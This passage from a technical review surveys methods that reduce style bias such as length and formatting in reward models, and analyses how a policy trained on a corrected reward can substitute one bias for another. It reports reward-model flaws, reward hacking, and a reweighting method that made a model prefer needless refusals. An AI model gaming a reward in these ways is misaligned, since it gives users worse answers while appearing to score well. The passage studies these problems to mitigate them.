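Nuisance directions can be estimated accurately when the nuisance is strong and distinct. Rajput altered pictures of clothing with an artificial nuisance confined to a few directions, then estimated those directions from the altered images. The estimates had an average cosine of 0.988 with the true directions (an angle of about 9 degrees). Projecting them out gave 76.2% accuracy on shifted test images, compared with 67.7% for a correction spread evenly over all directions and 44.4% for projecting out the wrong directions.

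A developer can avoid the cut-off between components by penalising every direction in proportion to its estimated variance. Shin and Sala's method does this, and their bound on the error of the whole matrix does not require an eigengap. This makes the penalty stable but not selective, so in the example with variances of 1.0 and 0.9, the method would penalise quality almost as heavily as length.

### Rotating the directions in a panel of judges

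The most direct experiment on tilted estimates concerns aggregated judge scores, not the activations of a reward model. Shin and Sala's method combines the scores that several language-model judges give to the same item. It alters the items' style, has the judges score them again, and collects the changes in a matrix Ḡ. Each judge supplies one coordinate, so a direction is a pattern of judges whose scores move together. The method then corrects each vector of scores x by

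$$\tilde x = x - \alpha\,\frac{\bar G x}{\kappa_{\max}},$$

where κ_max is the largest eigenvalue of Ḡ and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. With α = 1, the correction removes the most sensitive direction completely and less sensitive ones partly.

For the rotation experiment, they simulated 24 judges whose scores depended on two quality factors and two nuisance factors, so they knew the true directions. They rotated the estimated nuisance directions towards quality by up to 30 degrees and calculated the effect at each strength, without sampling error. The figures below follow from their formulas. The first result column gives the largest remaining response to a nuisance factor, where 1 means no correction, and the other columns give the largest change to the quality component.

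| Rotation towards quality | Nuisance response left, α = 1 | Change to quality, α = 0.5 | Change to quality, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 5° | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 15° | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| 30° | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Stronger attenuation reduces the nuisance without affecting quality if the directions are exact. If they are tilted by an angle θ, it also damages quality by α sin θ, which grows in proportion to the attenuation strength α. A developer who measures only the remaining nuisance response would not notice this damage, because that response hardly changes with the tilt. Even with exact directions, a response of 0.75 remains, because the correction removes only a quarter of the weaker nuisance.

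On real data, the best attenuation strength, α, varied widely. Shin and Sala chose it for twelve datasets using labelled validation examples. They selected full strength for two and no attenuation for three, and on two others results got worse beyond moderate strength. Tilted directions would produce this pattern, but the experiments do not establish that they caused it. The tuning also relied on labels of the intended target, whereas a developer correcting a reward model often has only preference labels that style has already influenced. Tuning α on those labels would favour keeping the bias.

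Another of their simulations distinguishes error caused by flawed rewrites from error caused by having too few pairs. The estimated directions got worse as more rewrites changed quality as well as style, or as those changes grew larger. This error remained even when the researchers used exact averages over infinitely many pairs. When the rewrites preserved quality, 32 to 64 pairs of each kind gave most of the achievable improvement. Once a developer has a few hundred pairs, better rewrites are therefore likely to help more than additional ones.

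### Rewrites that change more than the named attribute

Changing length or tone usually requires a language model, whose edits are less precise than those of a program that strips Markdown. Shin and Sala used automatic checks to keep only rewrites that preserved all the numbers and the count of negations, added no web addresses, shared enough words with the original, and fell within a set range of lengths. On a dataset of research papers, the language model's rewrites failed the number check so often that Shin and Sala used only mechanical edits.

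A rewrite can pass all these checks and still change the quantity that the judges should measure. One of their published examples is a restaurant review that judges rate from one to five stars. The original says "I love the outside patio and bar area" and "really like this place a lot better". The concise version calls the area "nice" and reduces the second phrase to liking the place "more". A judge that lowers its rating by a fraction of a star may be responding correctly to a less enthusiastic review, but the method would record the change as sensitivity to length.

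Language models also make changes that weren't requested, such as correcting typing errors, tidying the grammar and replacing unusual phrases with ones they use more often. These changes may raise or lower a reward model's score, as Fein and colleagues' result on model-typical writing suggests.

*RATE* (Reber et al., 2024) rewrites each response twice to cancel the error introduced when the rewriting model changes more than length. Suppose a long response has a base score of b, its length adds 0.2, and the rewriting model's tidying adds 0.5 whether the response is rewritten once or twice. The original scores b + 0.2 and a shortened rewrite scores b + 0.5, so comparing them makes length appear to lower the score by 0.3. Lengthening the shortened rewrite gives a score of b + 0.7, and comparing the two rewrites recovers the true length effect of 0.2.

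| Version of the response | Score |
|---|---|
| Long original | b + 0.2 |
| Rewritten to be short | b + 0.5 |
| Short version rewritten to be long again | b + 0.2 + 0.5 |

Comparing the original with its short rewrite gives a length effect of −0.3, which has the wrong sign. Comparing the two rewrites gives 0.2, because both contain the tidying and its effect cancels out. For responses that start short, RATE lengthens them and then shortens them again. Averaging over responses that start long and those that start short gives the average effect of length.

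RATE requires that unwanted changes add the same amount to the score on average, whichever way the rewriter changes the attribute and however many times it has rewritten the text. A second rewrite that polishes the text further would violate this. Length is a more serious problem because a model that lengthens a response normally adds information, which then appears in only one of the two versions being compared. RATE removes the rewriter's general influence on the score, but it still measures the combined effect of the extra words and the information in them.

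Reber and colleagues also examined the naive estimate, which subtracts the average reward of short responses from that of long ones. It overstated how strongly public reward models favoured length, because the long responses also differed in other ways that the models rewarded. When they strengthened the correlation between the attribute under study and another attribute in a controlled test, the naive estimate changed with the correlation, while RATE's estimate stayed nearly constant. A direction taken from the average difference between long and short responses is confounded in the same way.

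RATE measures scores, but the same subtraction also suits activations. A developer can compute Δ between the first and second rewrites instead of between the original and the first. This would also solve a problem with using principal components. Leaving the matrix uncentred preserves a bias that affects every pair equally, but it also preserves the constant effect of the rewriter's tidying, so tidying gets counted as style. Comparing two rewrites removes that effect and keeps the constant effect of the attribute. This assumes that tidying shifts the activations by the same average vector each time, a stronger requirement than shifting a single score by the same amount.

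### What linear erasure guarantees

Concept erasure avoids relying on one direction by trying to remove all linearly readable information about an attribute from a set of activations. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative null-space projection (INLP), which trains a linear probe for the attribute, projects out its direction, and repeats until a new probe does no better than guessing. Fein and colleagues' probe test corresponds to the first round of INLP.

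INLP's repeated projections remove the attribute but can remove much else. In the example with activations s + q and q, the first round leaves both activations equal to q + s/2. The second probe then uses their sum, and projecting out that direction leaves both activations at zero, erasing quality along with style.

*LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) achieves the same goal in one step and with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations. Let C be the covariance matrix of the activations h, and let c be their covariance with the attribute, such as length. The corrected activations are

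$$h' = h - c\;\frac{c^\top C^{-1}(h-\bar h)}{c^\top C^{-1} c}.$$

The fraction is the output of a linear probe, and the vector c is the direction in which the activations move on average with the attribute. LEACE thus uses the probe to measure the attribute and c to determine what to subtract. In the example, the probe recovers s exactly, and LEACE subtracts it from the first activation, so both activations become q, fully preserving quality.

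LEACE guarantees that the corrected activations have zero covariance with the attribute. If the attribute is categorical, such as whether a response contains a list, every category then has the same average activation, so no linear classifier can predict the category better than a constant guess. For two categories, projecting out the difference of means also makes the averages equal and gives the same guarantee, but it usually changes the activations more than LEACE does.

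A reward head is linear, so applying LEACE to the last layer makes the reward uncorrelated with the attribute. LEACE guarantees nothing else about the reward, and zero correlation can be the wrong goal. For the four answers made of facts and padding, erasing total length turns reward A into half of reward C, which deducts for padding, just as subtracting the fitted length curve did. A developer can avoid this by fitting LEACE on counterfactual pairs, provided the two versions in each pair have the same content.

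The guarantee also does not extend to non-linear classifiers. Suppose an activation is 0 for plain responses and either −1 or +1, equally often, for bulleted ones. Both groups average 0, so no linear classifier can distinguish them, but squaring the activation identifies every bulleted response. If a developer applies erasure in an early layer, the later layers are non-linear and may recover the attribute in this way, whereas a fixed linear head at the last layer cannot.

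The averages match only on the data used to fit the correction. After erasure, bulleted and plain answers may have equal averages for cooking questions but not for programming questions.

### Checks before using a direction

The first test of a nuisance direction is whether it works on held-out domains. A direction estimated from school mathematics should also reduce sensitivity to verbose rewrites of medical or legal answers, including rewrites by a different language model. Kirti and Zylberberg estimated their nuisance directions on one set of images and projected them out of another, which raised accuracy. They also tested the directions from each of their eleven corruptions on all the others. Testing length, bold text, lists and tone against each other in the same way would show which corrections transfer.

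However, a direction can transfer between nuisances for an undesirable reason. Shin and Sala estimated directions from changes in formatting and tested them on answers with fabricated references. The correction reduced sensitivity by 91% to 102% as much as one estimated from fabricated references. When they instead estimated directions from references and tested them on formatting, the figure was 60% to 75%. They conclude that different nuisances affect overlapping directions. But the panel had only ten judges, and the test measured only how far scores moved. A direction along which all judges raise their scores together would transfer well and would probably reflect quality too.

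A second check is whether different estimators agree, which takes little compute to test. A developer can compute the difference of means on two random halves of the pairs, then compare the two results with each other, with the leading principal component and with the direction of a probe. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two directions. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, so 0.3 is far above chance, but it corresponds to an angle of 73 degrees. Even a cosine of 0.87 corresponds to 30 degrees, the angle that reversed a decision in the two-feature example.

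If directions estimated from random halves of the pairs disagree, that clearly indicates sampling error. Agreement is weaker evidence that the direction is correct, because every estimator will find the same wrong direction if the rewrites consistently also change quality. Comparing directions estimated from different sources of pairs, such as mechanical edits and two unrelated rewriting models, tests for this problem.

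A random-direction control tests whether the choice of direction matters. Rajput proves that a penalty on r random directions in d dimensions equals, on average, an isotropic penalty at r/d of the strength. Penalising ten random directions in 4,096 dimensions is therefore equivalent, on average, to an isotropic penalty at about 0.25% of the strength, so beating this control is weak evidence that the choice of direction matters. The comparison is fair only if the penalties on estimated and random directions have similar total strength, and the estimated directions should also beat an isotropic penalty.

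Penalising the wrong directions as a control can show that an apparent success had another cause. Rajput's penalty on estimated directions cut the word error rate of the speech recogniser Whisper from 23.3% to 14.6%, but a penalty on the wrong directions cut it to 14.0%, and further training without any penalty cut it to 13.9%. Penalising the estimated directions made the network's internal representations more stable but did not cause the better transcriptions.

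Finally, a developer needs to use labels that do not depend on style, such as verified answers, to test whether the reward model still ranks answers correctly by quality after the penalty is applied. The test should include pairs of answers with the same style, pairs where the better answer is plainer, and pairs where the better answer is longer because it contains a necessary step or caveat. In the two-feature example, only the last kind of pair revealed the tilt.

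A developer can use the same labels to check the direction itself, by computing a quality direction from correct and incorrect answers in matching styles and measuring its cosine with the nuisance direction. A tilt of 30 degrees towards quality gives a cosine of 0.5. Subtracting the overlapping part from the nuisance direction would restore the exact length direction in the example. In practice, this protects only the kind of quality represented in the labelled answers, so a direction corrected using arithmetic answers could still penalise a useful explanation.

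## Reducing style bias without naming a direction

Some methods try to reduce a reward model's reliance on style by changing its training pairs or its structure. They do not require developers to specify where style lies in the network, so they avoid the risk of estimating a nuisance direction wrongly. They still need some way to tell style from substance. Depending on the method, this comes from a labelling rule, human judgement, a benchmark or an assumption about which features are worth keeping.

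### Pairing prompts with other prompts' answers

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) builds new training pairs from the fact that a response's relevance depends on the prompt, while padding looks much the same whatever the prompt. For each prompt, it takes the prompt's own two responses and the four responses to two other randomly chosen prompts. These six responses give 14 new comparisons. In eight of them, a response to the prompt is paired with a response to a different prompt, and the on-topic one is labelled as preferred. In the other six, both responses are off-topic and the label is a tie.

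Length does not help to predict the winner in the eight pairs that have one. Suppose chosen responses average 300 tokens and rejected ones 200. On average, an on-topic chosen response is then 50 tokens longer than the off-topic responses it is paired with, and an on-topic rejected response is 50 tokens shorter, so the differences cancel out. But in the original data, the chosen response was longer about 60% of the time.

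Training on the enlarged dataset does not necessarily remove every causal effect of artefacts such as length on the preference, although Liu and colleagues argue that it does. Every new pair contains at least one off-topic response, so the only comparisons between two relevant answers are the original, biased ones. A network could fit all the data by scoring relevant answers above off-topic ones and, when both answers are relevant, scoring the longer one higher. The method works to the extent that the network uses the same length feature whether or not both answers are relevant.

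The method worked well in the paper's experiments, which used Gemma-2-9B to compare two responses directly instead of scoring each one. Adding only the new pairs that a first model predicted badly increased the data from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The gain was largest on Chat Hard, a subset of trick questions (51.5% to 65.6%), while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. When the models selected the best of 64 responses, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 40.5% to 62.8%, and the average answer shrank from 2,992 to 1,770 characters. With DPO, the win rate was 52.5%, against 33.5% for the ordinary model and 48.3% for ODIN. Without the ties it was still 51.7%, so most of the improvement came from the relevance pairs.

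The team also added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the chosen responses. In best-of-N selection, the ordinary model favoured responses with the phrase, and the model trained on recombined pairs favoured them less. Nothing in the method refers to the phrase, so this is direct evidence that the method can reduce a bias nobody has named.

However, clear writing and correct grammar do not depend on the prompt either, and the ties treat them as artefacts. Refusals are a more serious problem. If a prompt is harmful, the labelling rule ranks an on-topic harmful answer above a refusal borrowed from another prompt. Safety accuracy still rose by five points in the original experiments. But *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to 70,000 pairs, and safety accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.0%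 for a 9-billion-parameter model and from 83.2% to 68.9% for a 2-billion-parameter one. The paper adapted the method to models that score one response at a time, which may have contributed to the drop.

### Editing answers instead of borrowing them

Crome, presented by Srivastava and colleagues in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), specifies the qualities a reward model should respond to instead of the styles it should ignore. A language model lists the attributes that should matter for a prompt, such as accuracy, and rewrites answers to improve or worsen one of them. These causal augmentations teach the reward model to respond to each attribute. Neutral augmentations, which are pairs labelled as ties that differ mainly in other respects, teach it to ignore everything else. Developers using Crome don't need a list of styles, but the reward model may learn to ignore a good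 quality that is missing from the list of attributes. According to Wang and colleagues in *Patterning in Practice*, Srivastava and colleagues did not test Crome on RM-Bench, so its effect on pairs where the better answer is plainer is unknown.

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, also edit answers, but they name length as the attribute to correct, so their method is close to the penalties. They sorted responses into five length bins and sampled 50,000 pairs in which people had preferred the longer response. GPT-4o-mini then wrote about 945,000 variants, some with the same meaning but the length of the rival response, and others with the same length but worse content.

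A reward model scored each original pair and then the versions with matched lengths. Kim and colleagues classed a pair as length-biased if the model's preference reversed in more than half of those versions, which was true of 47% of pairs. For these pairs, they trained on the reversed preferences and on pairs in which an original answer beats its degraded copy. This replaces the human label with the reward model's preference at matched lengths. If shortening an answer removed something useful, the reversal was correct for the shortened version, but the new label is wrong for the original answer.

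On Chatbot Arena pairs in which people preferred a much shorter response, the correction raised the reward model's accuracy from 24.9% to 49.3%. This removed a strong bias towards length, but the model still did no better than guessing. Its accuracy on RewardBench was also close to chance before and after the correction (48.6% and 50.6%), so the experiment cannot show whether the correction preserves a model's ability to identify better responses.

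Training with LoRA, which updates only small add-on matrices, left accuracy on the Chatbot Arena pairs at 24.8%. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the limits of partial training, but the pairs themselves may also be responsible. When both responses have the same length, training gives a linear reward no signal about its weight on length, so an existing bias can remain. A penalty on sensitivity, or a tie between long and short versions of one answer, would push that weight towards zero.

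### Curation at scale

The *Skywork-Reward-V2* models rely on 26 million preference pairs that people and language models selected from a pool of 40 million, rather than on edits or a stated list of styles.

The benefit depends on the network as well as the data, according to scores that Wang and colleagues reproduce. In the versions based on Qwen3, accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard split rises from 54.8% with 0.6 billion parameters to 70.1% with 8 billion, while Easy accuracy stays between 90% and 93%. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 version does much better on Hard than its Qwen3 equivalent, but also on Normal (95.0% against 85.7%), so part of its lead on Hard comes from better judgement in general.

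Scores on Easy did not fall as scores on Hard rose. But curation removes only the patterns that the curators' checks reveal, and nobody can tell from the 26 million pairs which styles the curation neutralised. The series still has the bias against wordy mathematics that Fein and colleagues found.

### Patterning

*Patterning in Practice* keeps the existing pairs and changes how much each one counts. Wang and colleagues estimate how giving a training pair more weight would change the model's losses on the three RM-Bench splits. They call this estimate a susceptibility, the term physicists use for a material's response to an outside field. The procedure has five steps:

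1. Train an ordinary reward model, here Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 Skywork pairs.
2. Generate many slightly different networks around it by continuing to train with random noise while pulling the weights back towards the trained model. The team drew 100 samples from each of four such runs.
3. Measure every sampled network's loss on each training pair and each split, and compute how the two vary together.
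4. Find the smallest reweighting of the pairs that should move the three split losses in a chosen direction.
5. Train a new reward model on the reweighted pairs.

In the third step, the susceptibility of split i to pair j is

$$\chi_{ij} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_i,\; \ell_j - L\big),$$

where φᵢ is the loss on the split, ℓⱼ the loss on the pair and L the average training loss. Suppose there are only two sampled networks, with equal average training loss. One has a loss of 0.4 on the pair and 0.9 on Hard, and the other has 0.6 and 0.7. The covariance is −0.01, so the susceptibility is +0.01. Networks that fit this pair better do worse on Hard, and giving the pair more weight should therefore raise the Hard loss.

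The fourth step sets the weight of pair j to

$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,\chi_j^\top\big(\chi\chi^\top\big)^{-1} d\mu,$$

where χⱼ holds the pair's three susceptibilities, dμ is the target and α the strength. The matrix in the middle allows for losses that move together. The main target was (2, −1, −2) for Easy, Normal and Hard, which means raising the loss on Easy and lowering it on the other two. About 5% of pairs received negative weights. For these, the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses, a rough substitute that can be much stronger than the formula prescribes. If the model's score gap on a pair is 2, swapping multiplies the training step by e², or about 7.

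The results below are averages over five training runs. The third and fourth rows show attempts to correct a side effect of the main target.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Main target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Main target, refusal pairs reset | 76.7 | 70.7 | 57.0 | 68.1 | 76.0 |
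| Separate targets for each domain | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With the main target, Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and Easy accuracy fell by 14.0, so the average hardly moved. Most of the fall on Easy is not a real loss. A model with the same judgement and no reliance on style would score about 71% on all three splits, and the points above that level on Easy came from style. But the average conceals large differences between domains:

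| Domain | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 → 65.5 | 73.2 → 74.3 | 29.9 → 65.9 |
| Code | 73.0 → 73.2 | 52.2 → 52.9 | 29.1 → 29.4 |
| Mathematics | 88.7 → 77.3 | 60.6 → 58.4 | 21.4 → 35.2 |
| Safety, should refuse | 99.1 → 92.8 | 98.6 → 99.4 | 96.9 → 99.8 |
| Safety, should answer | 96.3 → 52.2 | 92.2 → 75.4 | 74.9 → 89.1 |

The gap between Easy and Hard closed completely in chat, but nothing changed in code. On harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, the bias reversed, and even the score on the Normal split fell by 17 points.

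### Tracing the side effect

Each weight belongs to a particular pair, so Wang and colleagues could look for the cause of that reversal. The right response to such a question is a proper answer and the wrong one is a refusal, so the right one is usually longer. They searched the training data for pairs with the same structure and found 2,112 in which a full answer was preferred to a refusal less than half as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 overall, and the method had swapped the labels of 27% of them, so it had taught the model to prefer short refusals.

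The team reset those weights to 1 and trained again. Easy accuracy on these questions rose from 52.2% to 83.0%, recovering about two thirds of the loss, and overall Hard accuracy did not fall. This diagnosis is stronger than most correction methods allow because it identifies the responsible examples and confirms their role by experiment.

Setting separate targets for five domains avoided most of the damage without a manual repair, but it lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points, three times as much as the main target did. It also swapped the labels of 18% of pairs.

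The weights from the main target correlated at −0.23 with how much longer the chosen response was. Their weaker correlations with headings and lists almost vanished among pairs of similar length, so this version acted mainly on length, although RM-Bench also varies Markdown. Reweighting by length alone did much worse, with 46.3% on Easy, 72.0% on Hard and a drop of 9.4 points on RewardBench 2. But the researchers scaled up the length effect more than fourfold without tuning its strength, so a weaker version might come closer to the main target's results.

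### Transfer to other models

Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors, so Wang and colleagues tested whether other models could reuse the weights from Gemma 2 9B.

| Model trained with the reused weights | Easy | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 85.8 → 68.1 | 41.5 → 57.6 | 71.5 → 68.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 87.7 → 71.7 | 44.3 → 57.9 | 79.4 → 77.2 |
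| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 → 84.2 | 46.6 → 49.4 | 77.9 → 77.3 |

Within the Gemma family, the weights worked about as well on models a quarter of the size and three times the size, so a developer could compute them on a small model and use them to train a large one. The effect on Llama was weak, well below the 9.2 points that SteerRM gained on a Llama reward model without retraining. Even partial transfer is an advantage of working on the data, because a nuisance direction estimated in one network cannot be copied into another with a different activation space.

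### When the benchmark is also the target

Wang and colleagues took their target from RM-Bench and also used it as the main test. None of its responses entered the training data, and it affected the weights only through three losses, so the model had little opportunity to memorise answers. But they compared RM-Bench results and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the target and its strength, so neither benchmark is a clean test.

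The experiment shows that reweighting can shift these particular losses in a chosen direction. It doesn't show whether the model also became less sensitive to emojis or to another rewriter's long answers. For one model, SteerRM's gain on Hard was four points larger when RM-Bench was used both to set up the method and to test it. For patterning, one could compute susceptibilities on half of the RM-Bench prompts and test on the other half, which would need another training run but no new sampling.

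Patterning also requires someone to name the styles. RM-Bench defines its style variants by length and Markdown, and the target depends on that choice. But patterning does not require locating those styles inside a network. This could help with a bias that people can illustrate with examples but cannot reduce to one direction, such as agreeing with users only when they are wrong.

### Reconstructing the prompt from the answer

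Lu and colleagues distinguish relevance from style, as *RRM* does, but they measure relevance. They trained a decoder to predict a prompt's internal representation from a response to it. The training data had 20,000 prompts with four responses each, three of them from different language models. The four responses should share the content that the prompt calls for, while their differences in style should average out. The decoder's error, s, measures how far a response strays from its prompt.

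In 87.7% of 300 test cases, the decoder had a lower error on the original response than on a wordier or more flattering rewrite. The error did not distinguish chosen from rejected responses (48.7%), so it contains almost no information about which answer people prefer.

The reward model then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-) + k\,(s^+ - s^-)\big).$$

Lu and colleagues prove that the best solution is the ordinary reward minus k·s. In the ideal case, the regulariser therefore has the same effect as subtracting a separate score after training, which is how Papadatos and Freedman used their sycophancy probe.

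With Gemma-2-9B, RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.2% to 86.8%, slightly above the 85.9% the team obtained with recombined pairs. Accuracy rose seven points on Reasoning and five on Chat Hard, but fell by between one and two points each on ordinary chat and safety. The team chose k by its RewardBench score, so these figures somewhat overstate the improvement. Best-of-8 selection improved only slightly, with a length-controlled win rate of 49.9% against 48.3%.

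Tests with rewritten answers are more informative about style. Given a longer and a shorter version of the same helpful answer, the ordinary model scored one length higher in about 75% of cases, while the regularised model scored each length higher almost equally often. The regularised model also scored an on-topic answer above a long, rambling one in 64.2% of cases, compared with 50.0% for the ordinary model.

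The decoder removes only the styles on which the four responses differ. If every language model answers a certain kind of question with bold headings, the headings remain, and they even help to predict the prompt. The method also works poorly on refusals, because a good reply to a harmful prompt departs from what the prompt asks. The researchers switched the regulariser off for the 7% of pairs where this conflict seemed greatest. Another difficulty is that a false answer on the right topic may let the decoder reconstruct the prompt as well as a true one would.

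### Limiting what the reward model can represent

InfoRM, which Miao and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses an information bottleneck. The network compresses each prompt and response into a random vector z, from which it computes the reward, and the loss includes a charge for the information that z carries:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x,y)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big).$$

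A rough calculation shows which features this removes. A yes-or-no feature carries up to 0.69 units of information, on the same scale as the loss. If annotators choose the longer response in 60% of pairs, knowing which response is longer lowers the loss by 0.02, so the penalty for using that feature outweighs the gain once β exceeds about 0.03. A feature that predicts 90% of choices lowers the loss by 0.37, so the penalty outweighs the gain only once β exceeds about 0.5.

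The bottleneck therefore removes weak predictors, whether or not they are stylistic. It would keep a strong, widespread preference for headings but might remove a preference for a caveat that matters in a few medical answers. Like an isotropic penalty, it doesn't specify which features are nuisances.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, impose more structure. Their model, BNRM, computes the reward as a sum of factors,

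$$r(x,y) = \sum_k \theta_k\,\Phi_k, \qquad \theta_k,\, \Phi_k \ge 0.$$

Here θₖ is the strength of factor k in this response, and Φₖ is the factor's weight across all responses. The network produces a probability distribution for each θₖ instead of a single value, to allow for uncertainty. Two more terms in the loss pull θ and Φ towards distributions that encourage sparsity, so that each response activates few factors and many factors have almost no weight. The hope is that style ends up in separate factors, which lose their weight.

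BNRM improved general accuracy. With Gemma 2B and 40,000 training pairs, RewardBench accuracy was 64.5% for an ordinary reward model, 71.2% for InfoRM and 72.5% for BNRM. On RewardBench, BNRM trained on 1,000 pairs matched an ordinary model trained on 20,000. With Gemma 2 2B and 400,000 pairs, however, InfoRM scored higher than BNRM, 80.7% against 79.5%.

The evidence on style is weaker than the drop in length correlation suggests. On RM-Bench's Hard split, the correlation between reward and response length fell from 0.488 to 0.123, but accuracy rose only from 33.6% to about 36%. Accuracy on the Easy split rose more, from 76.4% to 82.9%, so the gap between the splits widened from 43 to about 47 points. PRISM also had a low correlation and a wide gap.

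Duan and colleagues also report that the shared weights corrected an error in the factor strengths for a quarter of test pairs. This shows that the weights improve accuracy, but it does not show that the suppressed factors represented style.

The paper overstates its policy results. It reports that PPO with BNRM raised the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on eight tests from 62.8% to 75.0%, but the eight baseline scores in its table average 67.5%. Two reading and trivia tests account for nearly all of the remaining gain. For a second starting model, the same recalculation reduces the gain from 6.6 points to 0.2.

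### What a name gains and costs

| Method | Source of knowledge about style or quality | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| *RRM* | Rule that on-topic answers beat off-topic ones | 3.4 times as many training pairs |
| Crome | List of attributes that should matter | Rewriting answers with a language model |
| Kim and colleagues | Length of each response | About 945,000 rewritten answers |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | Judgements of people and language models | Selecting 26 million pairs |
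| Patterning | Benchmark with matched style variants | 2,000 processor hours, then retraining |
| Prompt reconstruction | Several answers to each prompt | Extra answers and a small decoder |
| InfoRM and BNRM | None beyond the preference labels | A few extra layers |

The two methods at the bottom of the table require the fewest resources and the least knowledge, but there is also the least reason to think they reduce style bias in particular, because we cannot tell from preference labels alone which features are nuisances. The data methods add information that the labels lack, so their effects on style are clearer.

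Improving accuracy on plain but correct answers can lower accuracy elsewhere, depending on the source of the improvement. Curation raised Hard accuracy without lowering Easy accuracy because the larger models also became better judges. Patterning left accuracy on matched styles almost unchanged. Its gains on Hard were mostly offset by losses on Easy, and its RewardBench 2 scores fell by 1.4 to 4.3 points. *RRM* gained 14 points on Chat Hard and lost four on reasoning.

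Correcting a style bias takes less work when the developer names the style. Fein and colleagues built their directions from contrasting responses and needed no retraining, whereas patterning requires extensive sampling and a new reward model. Naming the style also limits the correction to what the developer intended. Patterning unintentionally made the model prefer refusals, and the team working on it discovered this only because RM-Bench happens to include harmless questions that sound alarming.

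## What happens when a policy is optimised against the corrected reward

Developers usually fit and test a style correction on existing responses. The policy then trains on the corrected reward and generates new responses, favouring the kinds that reward scores highest. A correction can therefore pass every test on the existing responses and still lead the policy to write worse answers.

Suppose a reward model favours both length and a confident tone, and the policy's longer answers tend to contain more caveats. The reward for length leads the policy to write long answers, and their caveats keep its tone cautious. If a developer then removes that reward, an audit of the reward model will show that the length bias is gone and the confidence bias is unchanged. But the policy no longer has an incentive to write long, cautious answers, so its tone becomes more confident.

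*Reward Bias Substitution* builds a theory around cases like this one and tests it by training policies.

### How a correction can turn out

The theory compares a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. Both start from the same reference model and use the same KL coefficient β. The outcome depends on two differences between them: the change ΔJ in average true quality, and the change Δⱼ in the average of each spurious feature j that the correction did not target.

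| True quality | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Bias substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution (harmful) |

The right-hand column counts any change in another spurious feature, even a decrease. The table leaves out the targeted feature, so a correction for length that makes answers half as long without changing their quality has "no effect", although many users would welcome it.

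A developer can find the cause of overcorrection by applying the correction at several partial strengths. If some partial strength gives better answers than no correction, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the feature probably carried information about quality, as length does when longer answers are more complete.

The outcome can also depend on which responses the developer used to fit the correction. In one simulated case, the reward varied nonlinearly with the targeted feature. Fitting the correction on an audit set with low values of the feature produced a weight of −1.4, while fitting it on an audit set centred on the policy's usual values produced a weight of +1.0. The two corrections pushed the policy in opposite directions. The first led to contaminated success and the second to harmful substitution.

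### One audit, four outcomes

The first theorem states that no score computed on the audit distribution alone can separate successful mitigation, contaminated success, bias substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the score uses the true quality of every audited response. The proof constructs a single audit that fits four different outcomes. With names added to its abstract features, it runs as follows:

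1. Each response has a length, a confidence and an accuracy, scaled to average zero with a standard deviation of one. True quality is accuracy alone. The reward model adds up all three.
2. In the audit responses, the three features are independent. The correction finds a weight of 1 on length and subtracts it, which leaves confidence plus accuracy.
3. Four reference policies differ in how length correlates with the other two features in their responses. The audit does not involve these policies, so every audit score is identical in all four cases.
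4. For a reward with weights w on features with correlation matrix Σ, the KL-regularised objective moves the average features to Σw/β. Removing the weight on length therefore changes the other averages by

$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho_{\text{length, confidence}}}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{accuracy}} = -\frac{\rho_{\text{length, accuracy}}}{\beta}.$$

A reward for length also raises whatever accompanies length in the policy's own writing, and removing the reward reverses that effect. With β = 1, the four policies come out like this:

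| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The published proof uses a correlation of +0.5 between length and confidence, whereas the table uses −0.5. With the positive correlation, confidence falls after the correction, which still meets the definition of substitution. The argument works with either sign, but only a negative correlation makes the second bias grow, which is the outcome that should worry a developer.

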